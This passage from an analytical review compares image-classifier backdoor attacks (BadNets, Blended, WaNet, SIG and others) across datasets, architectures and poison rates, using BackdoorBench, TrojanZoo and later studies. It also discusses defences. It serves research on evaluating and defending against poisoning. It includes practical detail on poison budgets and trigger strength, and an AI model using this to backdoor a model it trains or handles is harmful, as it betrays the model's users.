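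The effect of patch size also depends on the dataset, even when image size stays the same. In the *BackdoorBench* supplement, Wu and colleagues varied the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using 32 × 32 images and PreAct-ResNet18 for both. With a single white pixel, BadNets scored 64.61% on CIFAR-10 and 92.25% on GTSRB. With the usual 3 × 3 patch, it scored 95.03% and 94.84%. One pixel covers 0.10% of either image, so image coverage can't explain the single-pixel gap of almost 28 points.

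### BackdoorBench's four datasets

Wu and colleagues compared their eight attacks on all four datasets at a 5% poison rate, using PreAct-ResNet18 throughout. Without a defence, ASR varied least across datasets for Blended and most for BadNets. BadNets did worse on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, which they attributed to those datasets being more complex. It did much better on Tiny ImageNet because they had enlarged its trigger.

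The larger trigger makes sense if the aim is to keep the patch equally visible, but the comparison then doesn't test what happens when images grow and the patch stays the same size. BadNets' recovery on Tiny ImageNet also can't show that this dataset is easier to attack than CIFAR-100. The results appear as a bar chart without numbers, so we can't calculate how closely the four rankings agree.

The tests of different trigger settings include some results for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but they conflict with the supplement's main results on whether BadNets or Input-Aware ranks higher on CIFAR-10. In the trigger tests, with a 3 × 3 patch, BadNets beats Input-Aware on CIFAR-10 by 95.03% to 89.22% but loses to it on GTSRB by 94.84% to 97.36%. The supplement's main results at a 10% poison rate list the same settings and the same BadNets score for CIFAR-10, but give Input-Aware 98.26%. With that score,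 Input-Aware beats BadNets on both datasets, so the ranking doesn't change.

Wu and colleagues also tested BadNets and Blended on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at a poison rate of 0.1%. The table compares the results with those for CIFAR-10 at the same rate and on the same network:

| Attack | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on ImageNet | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.23% | 75.86% | 69.21% |
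| Blended | 56.11% | 98.59% | 69.24% |

Blended wins by a wide margin on both datasets, but both attacks are far more effective on ImageNet, probably because more images are poisoned. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so at a poison rate of 0.1% the attacker alters almost 1,300 of them, about 26 times as many as the 50 altered in CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already warned that the poison rate alone doesn't measure the attacker's budget.

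On ImageNet, BadNets has a robust accuracy of only 0.33%, and the model assigns almost 24% of triggered images to neither the target class nor their true class. If the backdoor had failed on those images, the model should have classified most of them correctly, as it does with 69.21% of clean images. The reported attack success rate or robust accuracy may therefore be wrong.

Defences add another source of variation. Wu and colleagues found that two defences that look for unusual groups of training images, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, gave fairly similar results on all four datasets. Results for the other defences varied much more against particular attacks. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights, did better on CIFAR-10. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates images that the network learns unusually fast and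 then makes the network unlearn them, was very effective on Tiny ImageNet.

In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a much lower defence effectiveness rate on Tiny ImageNet than on the three other datasets. They also found that models recovered the true labels of triggered images less well as the number of classes rose, with the best results on CIFAR-10 and the worst on Tiny ImageNet. An attack's rank after a defence is applied can therefore change with the dataset, even if its rank without a defence stays the same.

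### Why clean-label attacks drop out

Clean-label attacks can poison only the target class, so their poison rate cannot exceed that class's share of the training set, which varies by dataset. In three of BackdoorBench's datasets, all classes are the same size, so the limit is one divided by the number of classes. GTSRB's classes differ in size, so its limit depends on the size of class 0, which BackdoorBench uses as the target.

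We can estimate the size of the target class, class 0, from failed models in the supplement. After certain defences, these models classify every image as class 0, which gives an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 0.48%. Class 0 therefore makes up 0.48% of the test images, and roughly 200 of the 39,209 training images if its share there is similar.

| Dataset | Images in the target class | Highest clean-label poison rate | Images needed for a 5% poison rate |
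|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10% | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 2,500 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| GTSRB | About 200 | About 0.5% | 1,960 |

At a 5% poison rate, the clean-label attacks SIG and Label-Consistent can run only on CIFAR-10. BackdoorBench's comparison of datasets therefore includes eight attacks on CIFAR-10 but only six on the other three datasets, and Wu and colleagues note this limit in the caption. Across the 2022 grid, the limit rules out both attacks at 5% and 10% on CIFAR-100, and at 1%, 5% and 10% on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB. With five networks, each attack is missing from 40 of the 100 undefended combinations of dataset, poison rate and network. A clean-label attack's absence from one of those rankings is therefore not evidence of how strong it is.

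An attack that reaches the limit can also lower clean accuracy. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, it puts the trigger on every training image of an airplane, so the model trains on no clean ones. If the model then misclassified every clean airplane but did as well as usual on the other nine classes, its clean accuracy would be 90% of 93.90%, or 84.5%. Label-Consistent's is 84.59%, and SIG's is between 84.47% and 84.75% at the five trigger frequencies that Wu and colleagues tried. Both attacks seem to have left the model unable to recognise airplanes without the trigger.

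The same damage would be much harder to notice on datasets with more classes. Misclassifying every clean image in one class would lower clean accuracy by about 9.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet. A ranking that penalises attacks for lost accuracy would therefore penalise the same clean-label strategy much more on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets.

Dirty-label attacks have no such limit, but at a fixed poison rate, the proportion of poisoned images in the target class varies by dataset. At 5%, the target class in CIFAR-10 has two genuine images for every poisoned one. In CIFAR-100 it has five poisoned images for every genuine one, and in Tiny ImageNet it has ten. Wu and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1% on the full ImageNet for this reason, since 0.1% of the images is about the size of an average class.

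A comparison can include clean-label attacks by giving them a lower poison rate. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) evaluates a defence against six attacks, five of them at a 10% poison rate. The sixth, a clean-label attack, poisons half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and all of it on Tiny ImageNet. That is 5% of all training images on CIFAR-10, about 0.25% on GTSRB and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. If the clean-label attack does worse than the other attacks on Tiny ImageNet, where its poison rate is a twentieth of theirs, the lower rate may be the reason.

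### What recent comparisons hold fixed

Newer papers routinely cover several datasets but seldom change only the dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger use a ResNet-18 and a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10, then a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) runs BadNets and Blended on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for GTSRB, but uses PreAct-ResNet18 on every dataset for WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack. The poison rate also differs between attacks, from 1% to 10% on Tiny ImageNet. These choices are reasonable for a paper about detecting backdoors, which needs a varied set of working attacks, but they make its success rates unsuitable for ranking attacks across datasets.

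*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) is better suited to that purpose. It uses five types of trigger on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with the same three networks and five random seeds per setting. However, it studies attacks with more than one target class, so its results aren't directly comparable with rankings of single-target attacks.

In *SoK*, the largest recent study, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found major inconsistencies in their experimental settings. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. The effectiveness of the defences varied substantially with the setup, and this variation reflects the choice of network as well as dataset.

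## Rankings across model architectures

TrojanZoo and the extended BackdoorBench seem to disagree about which networks are easiest to backdoor. TrojanZoo (Pang et al.) found ResNet-18 most vulnerable, followed by DenseNet-121 and then VGG-13. Only the Latent Backdoor, IMC and ESB attacks did about equally well on all three. The extended BackdoorBench (Wu et al.) compared PreAct-ResNet18, ConvNeXt-tiny and VGG-19 with batch normalisation. BadNets was especially strong on the VGG, the type of network that TrojanZoo ranks as hardest to attack. Blended scored about the same on every network, while SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally did worse on the VGG than on the other two.

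### How far the two suites disagree

The conflict is limited to BadNets, the only attack that appears in both comparisons. In both suites, several other attacks do worse on a VGG than on a ResNet.

The three attacks that barely changed in TrojanZoo are also weaker evidence than they seem. Pang and colleagues credit the stability of Latent Backdoor and IMC to their optimisation, and that of ESB to the module it adds to the network. But with the faint trigger used in most of their CIFAR-10 tests, the success rates of Latent Backdoor and IMC on the ResNet are already about as high as they can be, and ESB's is about as low as it can be. If they used the same trigger in this comparison, ESB could hardly have done worse on the VGG, and the other two may have been strong enough to reach the maximum on every network.

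Batch normalisation doesn't explain BadNets' strength on the VGG, because the 2022 BackdoorBench reports the same pattern on a VGG-19 without it. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, BadNets scores 94.36% on the VGG and 88.74% on PreAct-ResNet18. SSBA falls from 94.91% on the ResNet to 81.19% on the VGG, and WaNet falls from 85.50% to 3.96%.

Trigger opacity is a more plausible reason. BackdoorBench's BadNets patch is fully opaque. If a VGG needs a stronger signal than a ResNet to learn a trigger, a faint patch could do worse on the VGG than on the ResNet even though an opaque one does better. Results at low poison rates hint at such a threshold. With 1% of the images poisoned, BadNets scores 83.98% on the VGG and 74.73% on the ResNet, but with 0.5% it scores 3.71% on the VGG and 50.06% on the ResNet.

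Patch size complicates this explanation, as the success rates of BadNets with white squares of different sizes show:

| Patch | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | GTSRB, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 64.61% | 76.44% | 92.25% | 89.01% |
| 2 × 2 | 90.23% | 93.76% | 93.99% | 93.50% |
| 3 × 3 | 95.03% | 95.77% | 94.84% | 94.52% |
| 4 × 4 | 96.94% | 96.73% | 96.83% | 96.38% |
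| 5 × 5 | 97.87% | 97.03% | 97.49% | 96.40% |

On CIFAR-10, the VGG is much more vulnerable than the ResNet to a single-pixel trigger, but the difference disappears as the patch grows. A VGG therefore doesn't always need a stronger trigger, at least when strength is measured by patch size. On GTSRB, the ResNet is slightly more vulnerable at every patch size, so BadNets' advantage on the VGG also depends on the dataset. A direct test would run BadNets at several opacities on both networks in the same suite, which nobody has done yet.

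The GTSRB runs also contain a clear rank reversal. At the default settings, Input-Aware beats BadNets by 2.5 points on PreAct-ResNet18, but on the VGG it reaches only 88.97%, compared with 94.52% for BadNets. Wu and colleagues tried four other settings for the density of Input-Aware's trigger, and none reached 90% on the VGG.

### Five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

The 2022 supplement allows a wider comparison than either suite's own chart of architectures. The table gives attack success rates at a 5% poison rate, where fewer attacks are at or near 100% than at a 10% poison rate. The last row shows the range of clean accuracy across the eight poisoned models.

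| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-161 | MobileNetV3-Large | EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.61% | 97.98% | 96.62% | 97.33% | 74.83% |
| Label-Consistent | 99.50% | 43.06% | 13.72% | 95.91% | 4.21% |
| Low-Frequency | 98.03% | 86.04% | 82.56% | 94.53% | 72.09% |
| SIG | 97.09% | 96.76% | 95.21% | 96.22% | 99.14% |
| SSBA | 94.91% | 81.19% | 60.30% | 69.64% | 9.90% |
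| Input-Aware | 90.20% | 71.66% | 79.39% | 81.37% | 76.47% |
| BadNets | 88.74% | 94.36% | 79.87% | 90.00% | 5.89% |
| WaNet | 85.50% | 3.96% | 36.49% | 2.89% | 6.54% |
| Clean accuracy | 92–94% | 89–90% | 83–86% | 75–84% | 55–75% |

EfficientNet-B3 learned the ordinary task so badly that its results give little evidence of how a properly trained EfficientNet would behave. Among the other four networks, SSBA beats BadNets by 6 points on PreAct-ResNet18 but loses to it by 13 points on the VGG and by about 20 on both DenseNet and MobileNet. These gaps are far too large to be explained by a few test images. Wu and colleagues run most of their detailed analyses on PreAct-ResNet18, so a reader who relies on those analyses would overrate SSBA against BadNets for the VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet.

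Label-Consistent's rank changes even more. It's second on PreAct-ResNet18, seventh on the VGG, last on DenseNet and third on MobileNet. Blended ranks first on all four, and its score varies by only 3 points. SIG's score varies by less than 2. Both attacks lay one fixed pattern over the whole image. Low-Frequency does too, but its score varies by about 15 points, so a fixed full-image pattern helps but doesn't guarantee stability.

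In BackdoorBench, Kendall's tau between the attack rankings on PreAct-ResNet18 and the VGG is 0.36, and between those on PreAct-ResNet18 and DenseNet it is 0.29. The VGG and DenseNet rankings are much more similar, with a tau of 0.79. In TrojanZoo, tau was 0.96 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the network and trigger unchanged. The two suites run different attacks, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but changing the network reordered BackdoorBench's attacks much more than this change of dataset reordered TrojanZoo's.

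Much of the difference between networks disappears at higher poison rates. When the rate is raised to 10%, WaNet's score on the VGG rises from 3.96% to 88.90%, and Label-Consistent's rises from 43.06% to 97.46%. For these two attacks, the choice of network seems to have more effect on how many poisoned images the attacker needs than on how well the attack can eventually work.

### Whether shortcuts carry the trigger

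Both teams suspect residual connections, the shortcuts in a ResNet. An ordinary block of layers turns its input x into F(x), while a residual block outputs

y = x + F(x)

Suppose a block applies a function F to its input x, and the trigger changes that input by s. The output of an ordinary block changes by F(x + s) − F(x). If training has made F insensitive to the kind of detail in s, this change is close to zero and later layers receive almost none of the trigger. A residual block adds its input to its output, so its output changes by s + F(x + s) − F(x), and some of the trigger can get through even when F doesn't respond to it. DenseNet goes further by passing each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block. Pang and colleagues suggest that these designs help a network pass on trigger patterns for the same reason they help it extract useful features.

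The paper's follow-up experiment halved the gradients through the shortcuts while training IMC. Gradients are signals passed backwards through the network to determine how to adjust the weights or the trigger. With a very faint trigger, at an opacity of 0.1, this raised IMC's success rate slightly, mainly for small patches such as 2 × 2. An attacker can therefore gain a little by adapting the training to the architecture. The experiment doesn't test whether shortcuts carry the trigger forward, because the forward pass was the same in both versions.

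Wu and colleagues looked at the forward pass with a measure they call the backdoor activation ratio, calculated separately for each layer:

1. Take a trained model and a set of images, half of them clean and half with the trigger.
2. For each neuron in the layer, record how strongly it responds to every image.
3. Pick the k images that produce the strongest responses in that neuron, and calculate what share of them carry the trigger.
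4. Take the largest share found in any neuron of the layer as the layer's score.

Suppose k is 20. A neuron that responds to the trigger might have 18 triggered images among its top 20, which gives 0.9. A neuron unrelated to the trigger should have about 10, or 0.5. A layer's score shows whether at least one of its neurons separates triggered images from clean ones, and a plot of the scores shows how far through the network the backdoor is visible.

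Wu and colleagues drew these curves for models with a 1% poison rate and found that the area under the curve closely followed ASR across networks. The curves for the VGG varied widely and sometimes stayed very low even in the last layers. Those for PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny were much steadier. Of the three, only the VGG lacks residual connections. They therefore suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's activation, though they call these observations preliminary.

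The match with ASR is only a correlation. If a model never learned the backdoor, for whatever reason, its ASR will be low and few of its neurons will respond to the trigger, so the ratio and the ASR then measure the same outcome. A VGG-19 and a ResNet also differ in depth, layer width and the arrangement of their filters, so showing that shortcuts cause the difference would require training the same network with and without them and changing nothing else.

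The ratio also favours wide layers because it takes the highest score in each layer. With k at 20, the highest score in a layer of 512 neurons that all respond randomly and independently would be 0.8 or more about 95% of the time. A larger k reduces this problem, but comparing networks with different layer widths still requires a baseline from a clean model.

The 2022 results give more direct reasons to doubt that shortcuts amplify backdoors. DenseNet has more shortcuts than a ResNet, yet SSBA, Low-Frequency and Label-Consistent all do worse on it than on the VGG. MobileNetV3 also contains residual connections, yet WaNet fails completely on it at a 5% poison rate. If shortcuts amplified backdoors, BadNets should also be weaker on the VGG, but on CIFAR-10 it's usually stronger there.

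Clean accuracy offers a simpler but also incomplete explanation, since a network that learns the ordinary classes well may also learn the trigger well. TrojanZoo's three networks rank in the same order on clean accuracy (95.37%, 93.84% and 92.44%) as on vulnerability. In the 2022 BackdoorBench, the VGG is more accurate than DenseNet, and five of the eight attacks at a 5% poison rate do best on the ResNet, next best on the VGG and worst on DenseNet. But MobileNet is less accurate than DenseNet, and seven of the eight attacks do better on it.

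### BackdoorBench's vision transformer

In 2022, Wu and colleagues also attacked ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate. The table compares the six attacks they ran with the results for PreAct-ResNet18 at the same rate:

| Attack | ASR, ViT-B/16 | ASR, PreAct-ResNet18 | Clean accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy, PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Consistent | 99.84% | 99.92% | 86.87% | 84.59% |
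| Blended | 99.72% | 99.92% | 96.47% | 93.47% |
| SSBA | 97.58% | 97.86% | 96.30% | 92.88% |
| Input-Aware | 96.28% | 98.26% | 92.10% | 90.67% |
| BadNets | 94.11% | 95.03% | 94.58% | 91.32% |
| SIG | 92.60% | 98.27% | 87.01% | 84.48% |

Every attack scores lower on the transformer, but only SIG loses more than 2 points. SIG, which uses faint stripes as its trigger, drops from third place to last. Tau between the two rankings is 0.40, and SIG is in three of the four reversed pairs. The fourth pair is SSBA and Input-Aware, which are less than half a point apart on the ResNet.

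Clean-label attacks do the same damage to the transformer as to the ResNet. Without poisoning, the transformer's clean accuracy is 96.56%, and it would fall to 86.90% if the model misclassified every clean airplane. Its measured clean accuracy under both Label-Consistent and SIG is within 0.2 points of that lower figure. ImageNet pretraining evidently didn't protect its ability to recognise airplanes.

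This earlier training, which PreAct-ResNet18 did not have, is also one reason not to credit the small differences to the transformer design. The transformer also received enlarged images, on which the BadNets square measures 21 × 21 pixels. In the bottom right corner, the square covers all of one of the transformer's 196 tiles, which are 16 × 16 pixels each, and parts of three others. On the original 32-pixel-wide image, the square would have covered a small part of one tile out of four.

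Applying a defence changes the ranking of attacks far more than changing the architecture alone. On PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poison rate, for example, Anti-Backdoor Learning cut the success rates of seven of the eight attacks below 1% but left Input-Aware at 90.16%. On VGG-19, SSBA fell to 8.69% and the other seven stayed above 86%. On the transformer, five of the six attacks stayed above 86%. The sixth, BadNets, fell to zero, but the model's clean accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

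Fine-tuning on clean images left Blended with an ASR of 96.11% on PreAct-ResNet18. On the transformer, it reduced the ASR to 7.24% but also cut clean accuracy from 96.47% to 41.36%, too low for the model to be useful. Wu and colleagues conclude that defences proven on convolutional networks may not suit transformers. However, they used the same settings for both, so better settings might make some of these defences work on transformers.

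### Giving every network the same head start

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, removed the difference in earlier training. They started all five of their networks from weights trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then trained them on poisoned data. Two of the networks are transformers, ViT and a variant called DeiT. The other three are convolutional: VGG-11, ResNet-18 and BiT, a network designed for large-scale pretraining. Fewer than 10% of the images carried a trigger. The table gives the success rates:

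| Attack and dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 98.47% | 97.82% | 96.95% | 97.17% | 97.09% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 96.46% | 95.62% | 91.21% | 94.33% | 94.77% |
| BadNets, Tiny ImageNet | 98.02% | 95.77% | 88.57% | 96.16% | 96.94% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.71% | 99.92% | 99.99% |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 99.74% | 98.27% | 99.48% | 99.74% | 99.98% |
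| WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | 99.99% | 98.53% | 99.21% | 99.98% | 99.99% |

BadNets does best on ViT on all three datasets, but by less than 2 points over the best convolutional network. On Tiny ImageNet, it does worse on DeiT, another transformer, than on ResNet-18 and BiT. Doan and colleagues conclude that transformers are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks, and perhaps slightly more vulnerable to patches. They observed similar results for a single-pixel trigger and a reflection trigger.

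VGG-11 has the lowest BadNets score on every dataset. This conflicts with BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 results but agrees with TrojanZoo, even though the networks in this study learned from poisoned images and the attacker didn't control training. TrojanZoo's threat model therefore can't be the only reason BadNets does poorly on a VGG.

In one study, WaNet beats BadNets in all 15 combinations of network and dataset. In the 2022 BackdoorBench at a 10% poison rate, BadNets beats WaNet on all five convolutional networks. The ranking of this pair therefore depends more on the study than on the network. The two studies differ in pretraining and in who controls the training, and either difference could explain the reversal.

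WaNet's near-perfect scores also don't account for lost clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, ViT has a clean accuracy of 86.46% with a BadNets backdoor but only 77.48% with WaNet. ResNet-18 has almost the same clean accuracy with either attack, at 68.67% with BadNets and 68.23% with WaNet. A ranking that penalised lost accuracy could favour BadNets on ViT and WaNet on ResNet-18.

### How transformers respond to patches and overlays

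Doan and colleagues found a clearer difference when they divided each test image into a grid of tiles and randomly deleted some of them. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ViT lost little clean accuracy even with almost half the image gone, while the convolutional networks lost much more. However, the success rate of BadNets fell sharply on ViT after a small part of the image was deleted, and fell less on the convolutional networks.

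In several tests on convolutional networks, BadNets' success rate rose as more tiles were removed, although this made the trigger more likely to be missing. The blank tiles themselves may have caused some of those target-class predictions. Doan and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks and their backdoors depend on smaller regions of the image than ViT does.

Shuffling the tiles, by contrast, sharply reduced ViT's clean accuracy but barely changed the success rate of the reflection trigger, which covers the whole image. This suggests that ViT can recognise the overlay from fragments in any position but needs the right arrangement to recognise an object. Deleting tiles therefore weakens patches relative to overlays on ViT. Doan and colleagues use ViT's responses to deletion and shuffling to detect triggered images.

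A year later, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also reported, in the abstract of *You Are Catching My Attention*, that transformers are more sensitive than convolutional networks to triggers shaped like image tiles. They attributed this to self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer learns which tiles to relate to each other, because it lets a single tile influence how the model processes the entire image. They designed an attack to exploit this weakness. Their explanation fits the slight advantage BadNets has on ViT in Doan and colleagues' tests.

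Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* that methods for highlighting the image regions behind a model's decision pick out the trigger on transformers but not on convolutional networks. Covering the highlighted region and classifying the image again greatly reduced the attack's success rate on transformers. A patch that works slightly better on a transformer may therefore also be easier to block there.

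In BackdoorBench, Blended and SSBA worked on ViT-B/16 without redesign. Both reached an ASR above 97% and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022) argue in *TrojViT* that attacks designed for convolutional networks give poor results, including low clean accuracy, when transferred unchanged to transformers, but BackdoorBench's results don't support this as a general rule.

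Newer attacks aren't consistently more effective on transformers either. On GTSRB, the 2026 attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* did slightly worse on a vision transformer than on a small convolutional network. The attack doesn't rely on the victim learning a trigger from poisoned images, so it may depend on different network properties than BadNets or SIG do.

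## Rankings across poison rates, with no defence applied

With no defence in place, poisoning more images almost always raises an attack's success rate, but how much it rises, and at which poison rates, varies by attack. The table shows this for CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, using results that Wu and colleagues published in the 2022 supplement. Each attack's rank is in brackets.

| Attack | 0.1% (50 images) | 0.5% (250) | 1% (500) | 5% (2,500) | 10% (5,000) |
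|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 56.11% (1) | 93.30% (1) | 94.88% (1) | 99.61% (1) | 99.92% (1=) |
| Input-Aware | 47.32% (2) | 56.06% (4) | 79.18% (5) | 90.20% (6) | 98.26% (5) |
| SIG | 41.27% (3) | 82.43% (2) | 83.40% (4) | 97.09% (4) | 98.27% (4) |
| Low-Frequency | 12.72% (4) | 75.09% (3) | 86.46% (3) | 98.03% (3) | 99.28% (3) |
| Label-Consistent | 4.67% (5) | 18.61% (7) | 90.63% (2) | 99.50% (2) | 99.92% (1=) |
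| SSBA | 1.62% (6) | 35.67% (6) | 73.44% (7) | 94.91% (5) | 97.86% (6) |
| BadNets | 1.23% (7) | 50.06% (5) | 74.73% (6) | 88.74% (7) | 95.03% (7) |
| WaNet | 0.78% (8) | 1.12% (8) | 12.63% (8) | 85.50% (8) | 89.73% (8) |

Every attack's score rises with each increase in poison rate. Blended is always first or joint first and WaNet is always last, but the six attacks in between change order. Between the lowest and highest rates, 21 of the 28 pairs keep their order, six reverse and one ends in a tie, so Kendall's tau is 0.54. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far each attack moves in the ranking, is 0.72.

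The six reversals are weaker evidence than they look because the attacks involved have nearly equal scores at a 10% poison rate. Input-Aware, SIG, Low-Frequency and Label-Consistent all score between 98.26% and 99.92% at that rate, so none has a large lead over the others. For example, Input-Aware leads Label-Consistent by 43 points at a 0.1% poison rate and trails it by less than 2 points at 10%.

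A much clearer reversal happens between poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, where Label-Consistent goes from 31 points behind BadNets to 16 points ahead. Label-Consistent rises from 18.61% to 90.63% when the attacker poisons 500 images instead of 250, and moves from seventh place to second. A paper that describes its poison rate as "below 1%" and another that describes its rate as "about 1%" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about these two attacks.

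From the lowest poison rate to the highest, tau between neighbouring columns is 0.64, 0.57, 0.86 and 0.89. The gap between the best and worst attack is 92 points at 0.5% but only 10 points at 10%. Rates of 0.5% and 1% separate the attacks best, but the order is also most sensitive to the exact rate there.

At a 0.1% poison rate, four of the eight attacks score below 5%, and their order may be accidental. Label-Consistent scores 4.67% to BadNets' 1.23%, but the model it poisons assigns almost 29% of triggered images to neither the target class nor their true class, compared with less than 6% for BadNets. Label-Consistent's altered test images evidently confuse the model, which would misclassify some of them as the target class even without a backdoor.

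At high poison rates, success rates may all be too close to 100% to rank attacks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a 3 × 3 white square on 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training images. They tested three simple classifiers (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest) on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The lowest of the 18 success rates was 96.67%, and the random forest reached 100% in five of its six runs. Four of the 12 increases in poison rate lowered the success rate, but by no more than about three test images.

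This experiment tested only one attack, so it can't rank attacks, but it shows how quickly attack success reaches the ceiling on an easy dataset. These classifiers receive each pixel as a separate input, and the corner of a digit image is almost always black. A white square there is very easy to learn, so 400 poisoned images were enough. On CIFAR-10, BadNets needed more than 2,500 to pass 90% attack success.

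### Exceptions on other networks

PreAct-ResNet18 is the only one of the five networks in the 2022 supplement on which no score falls as the poison rate rises. With eight attacks, five networks and four increases in rate, there are 160 steps to check on CIFAR-10, and 14 of them lower the ASR. Ten of these are changes between scores below 10%, where the backdoor has failed anyway. The other four are large:

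| Attack and network | Change in poison rate | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, EfficientNet-B3 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 41.69% | 4.07% |
| Input-Aware, DenseNet-161 | 0.5% to 1% | 83.64% | 66.37% |
| Input-Aware, VGG-19 | 0.5% to 1% | 75.27% | 58.09% |
| Input-Aware, MobileNetV3-Large | 1% to 5% | 90.72% | 81.37% |

The SIG result is weak evidence about the effect of poison rate, because EfficientNet-B3 trained erratically. Its clean accuracy was 66.63% in the first of these two runs and 53.69% in the second. The other three falls all occurred with Input-Aware, possibly because it trains a new trigger generator in every run. Changing the poison rate therefore also changes the trigger, and a run with more poison could end up with a weaker one. But each result comes from a single run, so chance could also explain the falls.

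The network matters more for the poison rate at which attack success starts to rise. For BadNets, this rate is higher on VGG-19 than on PreAct-ResNet18, and higher still on MobileNetV3, where BadNets scores 3.29% at a 1% poison rate but 90.00% at 5%. At a 1% poison rate, BadNets ranks second on VGG-19, sixth on PreAct-ResNet18 and seventh on MobileNetV3. At 10%, it scores between 93% and 96% on all three.

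### Why attacks separate at low rates and bunch at high ones

Ordinary training gives poisoned and clean images total weights in the ratio p to 1 − p, where p is the poison rate. BackdoorBench uses batches of 128 images, so a typical batch contains about 13 poisoned images at a rate of 10%. At 0.1%, only about one batch in eight contains any.

In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues tracked the gradients of poisoned and clean images while a network learned the Blended backdoor. Poisoned images produced much larger gradients than clean ones at every poison rate, especially in early epochs, and their gradients were more similar to each other. At a poison rate of 0.1%, however, there were too few poisoned images for their combined gradient to dominate training.

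Attack scores may bunch together at high poison rates because even weak signals are then enough for the network to learn the backdoor, so all the scores approach the same upper limit. When few images are poisoned, the network learns the backdoor only if each one carries a strong and consistent signal.

Networks also forget poisoned images more easily when there are few of them, so a low poison rate makes what they learn about the trigger less stable. Wu and colleagues counted a forgetting event each time the model gave a training image its assigned label in one epoch and a different label in the next. The model often forgot poisoned images more times than clean ones at poison rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, but often fewer times at 5% and 10%.

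A stronger trigger can partly make up for a lower poison rate. In the extended tests, raising Blended's opacity reduced forgetting, as did raising the poison rate. Stronger triggers and higher poison rates also made the training loss on poisoned images fall faster. The trigger strength a benchmark sets for each attack therefore partly determines which attacks still work at a 0.1% poison rate. At a lower opacity, Blended might need many more poisoned images to reach the same score.

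The results only partly support the idea that triggers which vary from image to image should lose the most effectiveness at low poison rates. SSBA and WaNet use such triggers and almost completely fail at 0.1%. But Input-Aware, which generates a different pattern for every image, ranks second at that rate, while BadNets, which uses the same white square every time, ranks seventh. Input-Aware can adjust its trigger to the model during training, and the BadNets patch may be too small to withstand augmentation. WaNet's attacker also trains the model to ignore all warps except the chosen one, which makes the backdoor harder to learn.

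Wu and colleagues found a similar division when they measured how sharply the loss curves around the trained model. In a sharp region, a small change to the weights can raise the loss a lot. At a poison rate of 10%, the loss on triggered images was flat for Low-Frequency and SIG but could be very sharp for SSBA, WaNet, Input-Aware and BadNets. SSBA, WaNet and BadNets are also the weakest attacks at 0.1%. Input-Aware is again the exception, so sharpness at a high rate isn't a reliable guide to which attacks will work at a low one.

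### The same rate can mean very different numbers of images

A poison rate of 0.1% amounts to 39 images in GTSRB, 50 in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, 100 in Tiny ImageNet and about 1,280 in the full ImageNet.

We can use the ImageNet results for BadNets and Blended to roughly test whether the poison rate or the number of poisoned images matters more. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1,280 images would give a poison rate of about 2.6%. BackdoorBench did not test this rate, but we can estimate the success rates by interpolating linearly between its results at 1% and 5%, with poison rate on a logarithmic scale.

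| Attack | ImageNet, 1,280 images (0.1%) | CIFAR-10, 50 images (0.1%) | CIFAR-10, 1,280 images (2.6%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 75.86% | 1.23% | About 83% |
| Blended | 98.59% | 56.11% | About 98% |

Results on the two datasets are much closer when the number of poisoned images is matched than when the poison rate is matched. The comparison covers only two attacks, and BadNets' ImageNet score may contain an error, but the difference between 1.23% and 83% is too large for the choice of estimate to matter.

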